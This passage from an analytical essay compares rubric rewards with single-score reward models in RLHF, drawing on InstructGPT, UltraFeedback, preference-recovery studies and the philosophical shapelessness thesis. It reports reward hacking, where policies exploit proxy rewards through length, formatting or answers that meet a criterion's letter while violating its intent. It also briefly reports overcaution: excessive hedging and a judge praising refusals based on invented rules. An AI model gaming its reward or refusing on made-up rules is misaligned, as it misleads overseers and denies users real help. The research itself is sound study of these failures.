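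The two complaints come from different students, courses and kinds of assessment, so they can't show which way of marking does more harm. They do fit the mixed hypothesis, since the complaint about impression marking concerns length and the complaint about the list concerns dutiful coverage. They also make it harder to argue that box-ticking is peculiar to language models and so proves something about the meaning of "kind". Torrance's students presumably understood ordinary value words, but they still wrote to the criteria when their grades depended on them.

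## Whether a single overall score is free of hidden criteria

Many single-score rewards, like the SAT's essay marks, rely on a written guide or something similar. A critic of rubrics could therefore object that single-score training is not a real control, because if criteria shaped the score, itemizing them may have caused the training's failures too.

### Instructions to annotators

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained on human preferences. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the reward model learned only which answer in each pair ranked higher. The contractors' form also had eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer gave harmful advice, but the formula for training the reward model leaves them out, so the reward was a single score.

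The contractors still had written instructions. Under the guide for the final evaluations, answers should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and the guide gives examples of each. Helpful behaviour includes "Not giving overly long or rambling answers", and harmless behaviour includes treating people with "kindness, respect and consideration". In borderline cases, contractors were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. For the training labels, by contrast, contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness.

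Instructions like these can affect the policy. InstructGPT hedged too much, even on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect this was partly because they told contractors to reward epistemic humility, or admitting what one doesn't know. If so, a written criterion helped produce a formulaic habit through a single score. Different instructions might also explain why most of the reward models tested earlier gave lower scores to expressions of doubt.

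The researchers only suspect this, since they did not train a second model without the instruction. Even if they are right, the contractors ranked whole answers with the instruction in mind and gave no separate credit for humility, which is closer to implicit aggregation than to a tally.

### Criteria in datasets and judge prompts

Some preference data comes much closer to a tally. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers overall and separately on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, people rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which was defined as the amount of detail "relative to what is asked for in the prompt". A developer who averages such ratings and trains a reward model on the result has built a short additive rubric into the model, although it outputs one number.

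The separate ratings do seem to carry a little more information. When *UltraFeedback* combined its data with other open datasets, the reward model trained on the separate scores was about one percentage point more accurate at predicting human preferences than the one trained on the overall scores. This comparison didn't measure what a policy would do with the reward model.

Judge prompts can also contain lists of criteria. The judge prompt for MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat questions, lists factors such as "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". An answer can easily seem deeper and more detailed just because it is longer. The scoring prompt Liu and colleagues used for their bare score also had general rules, including one against giving more than the user asked for.

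But listing factors may change a judge's choices less than one would expect. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on four benchmarks that check whether a judge picks the better answer. Qwen3-8B averaged 82.0% with a prompt adapted from MT-Bench and 81.8% with no list. Qwen3-32B and Claude Sonnet 4 each did slightly worse with the MT-Bench prompt than with no list. The judges may already have been applying similar standards, though a judge can make different mistakes with each prompt and still have a similar average.

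The objection therefore applies somewhat to reward models trained on attribute ratings, and less to judges whose prompts mention a few factors. It applies very little to the Stack and RLCD settings in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, where answers grew longer although no annotator had worked from a list of criteria. People who use ChatGPT's thumbs buttons or vote in Chatbot Arena aren't given a list either.

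### Recovering a list from people's choices

People may apply criteria that nobody wrote down. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to recover such criteria from people's choices. A language model receives each pair of answers with the recorded choice and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges near-duplicates, tests how often each remaining principle matches the recorded choices, and keeps the best. A judge then uses this short list to try to reproduce choices on new pairs.

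The recovered list was easy to read, but the judge predicted ordinary human preferences about as well without it. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed all the recorded choices, so that the rejected answer counted as the winner. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices with no list and 66% with a list learned from 65 pairs.

That is a large gain, but the much simpler rule of reversing every verdict would have done better than the recovered principles. A judge that matches 27% of two-way choices will match 73% if all its verdicts are reversed. A researcher who didn't know about the reversal could still have learned of it from the principles.

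Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, started from the answers' text instead of asking a model for explanations. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such differences into a few recurring patterns, called features. It learned 32 features for each dataset, and about four were active in a typical pair. GPT-5 described each feature after reading five pairs that showed it strongly, and the researchers dropped features whose descriptions did not fit new pairs. They estimated how each feature related to people's choices with a regression like the one LMSYS applied to Chatbot Arena votes, again allowing for length.

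On Chatbot Arena data, answers with headings, lists and bold text won 19 percentage points more often. On HH-RLHF data, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 points less often. Across seven datasets, predicting which answer won from the features alone gave, on average, 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The comparison left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, so it covers the prompts where style probably matters most.

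Annotators' explanations offer some support. In one dataset, people had written down why they preferred one answer in a pair. Of these explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the four features active in that pair, while 33.3% matched at least one of four inactive features chosen at random.

Xie and colleagues built their list in a similar way to Findeis and colleagues, but they revised each criterion, for up to ten attempts, until a judge using it picked the recorded winner. They then kept the criteria that differed most from one another. After 70 pairs, new criteria added almost nothing, and they arranged about 60 criteria under five headings. With this list, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on the RewardBench2 benchmark, ahead of a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs.

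Xie and colleagues conclude that the information in human preferences is highly compressible. But the same judge, Qwen3-8B, scored 74.4% without the list, so the 70 pairs added only 6.5 points. The rest of its score came from its own training, which may have included millions of preferences.

### Why a readable list isn't a rubric reward

Finding a list of rules that fits people's choices doesn't show that the list produced them, just as a tennis coach can describe a player's serve in twenty rules even if the player never learned it from rules. Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles correlate with the choices but don't necessarily cause them, and that several lists may fit equally well. Some of the lists they recovered favored verbose or redundant answers, which the annotators probably didn't intend.

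*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric rewards, defines them as rewards that use criteria as a step in the calculation. Deleting a criterion from a rubric therefore changes the reward, whereas deleting a line from a list that Findeis and colleagues recovered from a set of choices does not change the reward model trained on those choices.

The recovered list may not even describe that reward model accurately. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models often favored vague answers. Yet Findeis and colleagues found that a principle favoring overly general and vague answers matched only about 27% of the relevant choices in two large human datasets, so people usually rejected such answers. The experiments used different data, but they show how a list recovered from people's choices could omit a bias in the model trained to predict those choices.

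*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) avoids this gap by looking for features inside the reward model itself. One feature responds to structured, analytical content, and another to ethical themes such as privacy and respect. GPT-4o wrote these descriptions after reading the texts that activated each feature. The descriptions make the model easier to inspect, but the model did not receive them as criteria during training.

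Movva and colleagues' results offer critics of itemization some support. Their prediction adds up the contributions of a few features, much as a rubric adds up verdicts, and it recovered two thirds of the reward model's advantage. Some single-score rewards may therefore behave rather like checklists on ordinary answers. But if this can happen when people simply choose the answer they prefer, then scoring answers overall doesn't avoid the problem, and written rubrics are not especially to blame.

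Ordinary answers are also an easy test. A list of criteria and a reward model may agree on most of them and still reward different tricks once a policy starts optimizing against either one. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared lists of criteria from six sources, most of them recovered from preferences. Judges using the best list matched 68.7% of new human choices. That list was also the hardest to exploit, but when a model tried to write answers that would score highly on a criterion while violating its intent, it still succeeded in 30% of attempts.

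### Training on lists and on overall scores

Xie and colleagues also trained a policy, which gives a rough idea of whether using a list makes style worse. A judge using their recovered list chose the better answer in each pair, and they trained Qwen2.5-7B on those choices with DPO. They compared the results with those of another team that had started from the same model. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard with and without the style adjustment.

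| Source of the training preferences | Win rate | Adjusted for style | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3% | 42.8% | −8.5 |
| AI judge | 51.0% | 44.4% | −6.6 |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1% | 50.3% | −4.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 50.8% | 46.4% | −4.4 |
| Checklists (other team) | 54.6% | 48.4% | −6.2 |
| Recovered list (Xie and colleagues) | 54.2% | 57.0% | +2.8 |

A large drop suggests that a model won many comparisons through length and formatting. Xie and colleagues' model is the only one that gained from the adjustment, and they attribute the gain to criteria such as clarity and conciseness. But they took the rest of the figures from the other team's paper, so differences in training or testing could explain part of the gap.

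The other team's own runs make a fairer comparison. Their checklist model lost 6.2 points, within the 4.4 to 6.6 range of the other three trained models, so checklists did not make style matter noticeably more in these runs. ArmoRM complicates the comparison because its single score combines predicted ratings on several named attributes, which means it has criteria inside it too. Its drop was the smallest of the four.

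### The shapelessness thesis

Defenders of thick concepts have another reply, which doesn't depend on finding a list. McDowell thought an outsider couldn't extend a community's value words to new cases without some grasp of why its members care about the things they praise. Sitting quietly with a grieving friend can be kind, and so can telling a joke or an unwelcome truth. If we describe these acts without evaluating them, we may find nothing they share that sets them apart from unkind acts.

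Philosophers call this the shapelessness thesis. It claims that no description free of evaluation captures what all kind acts have in common. The thesis allows that kindness depends on descriptive facts, so two acts alike in every descriptive respect must be equally kind. Debbie Roberts argued in 2011 that anyone who thinks thick concepts are irreducible is committed to the thesis. Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the encyclopedia entry on thick concepts discussed earlier, replied in 2014 that more general factors with no special connection to evaluation could explain shapelessness. If so, the thesis could be true and still show little about value words in particular.

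A defender of the thesis can argue that it also applies to a single score. Once training ends, a reward model is a fixed function that turns text into a number by arithmetic. Its formula has billions of terms and contains no value words. If kindness is shapeless, that formula must differ from kindness in some cases, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will produce those cases. On this view, the thesis predicts the failure of single-score training.

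Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against the thesis in 2000 that if kind acts shared no descriptive pattern, people could not learn the word "kind" from a limited number of examples and apply it to new ones. Reward models do learn from limited examples. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose data was not used to train them, while the contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. These choices concerned overall quality rather than kindness, and a defender of the thesis can reply that a pattern good enough for ordinary answers may still fail under optimization.

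But the defender's reply has a cost. If the thesis predicts formulaic answers from both kinds of reward, then formulaic answers after rubric training no longer favor it over the proxy hypothesis, which predicts them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks the thesis is 50% likely. They expect formulaic answers with a probability of 95% if it is true and 90% if it is false, because optimizing a proxy usually goes wrong anyway. Seeing formulaic answers should then raise their confidence only to

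0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 51%

Part of the original argument was that splitting the value into items destroyed its meaning. Once the defender blames any fixed formula, whether or not it splits the value, they can no longer use that explanation.

### Judges that understand value words

The defender's reply also assumes that every evaluator amounts to a descriptive formula. This is doubtful for a person who compares two answers and picks the kinder one, since they are using the concept itself rather than a description in its place. The same might be true of a language model that has learned the word "kind" from a vast amount of human writing. The fact that the model runs on arithmetic doesn't by itself rule this out, since few people doubt that humans can understand kindness on the grounds that brains run on chemistry.

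If such a judge understands the word, its single score is not the kind of formula that the thesis rules out. When training against it goes wrong, the cause must be something else, such as a weakness that the policy learned to exploit. If the judge doesn't understand the word, both the thesis and the proxy hypothesis predict the failure. Neither case favors the thesis over the proxy hypothesis. Whether language models understand value words is an open question. Liu and colleagues' judge praised refusals based on invented rules, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that they do.

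Rubrics can also use value words. The InstructGPT guide mentions kindness without defining it, and several recovered principles use words like "overly", which mean little without some idea of what the reader needs. A rubric could ask whether an answer is patient, attentive and free of condescension. The shapelessness thesis does not rule out such a list, because its terms are themselves evaluative.

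### A cleaner control

The thesis is about vocabulary, while the dispute over rubrics is about splitting a value into items. Researchers can vary these separately. For the message about the baby's fever, a judge could work from either of two lists and score with each list in either of two ways:

| What the judge reads | One overall score | Separate credits |
|---|---|---|
| Value words: patient, attentive, not condescending | Run 1 | Run 2 |
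| Plain descriptions: asks the baby's age, names a next step, stays under 100 words | Run 3 | Run 4 |

If separate credit makes answers formulaic, runs 2 and 4 should become more formulaic than runs 1 and 3. If the lack of value words is the cause, runs 3 and 4 should become more formulaic than runs 1 and 2. The proxy hypothesis predicts little difference among the four if they are properly matched. To test the shapelessness thesis, the researchers would repeat the experiment with a quality that has a plain description, such as giving the correct dose. The thesis predicts that replacing value words with descriptions will do more harm when the quality is kindness than when it is giving the correct dose.

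A fifth run would use a single score with as few hidden criteria as possible. People would see two answers and one question, "Which is kinder?", with no guide, examples or attribute ratings. A reward model would learn from these choices alone. The reward model and the policy would both start from models without earlier preference training, because a chat model may have picked up habits from the instructions given to other annotators. Other people who had not seen any of the lists would then compare the trained policies' answers using the same question, and the researchers would measure style separately.

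People would still bring their own ideas of kindness to the task, which no experiment can remove. But if the fifth policy also became long-winded and effusive, the researchers could not blame a written list, because its reward would not have used one.
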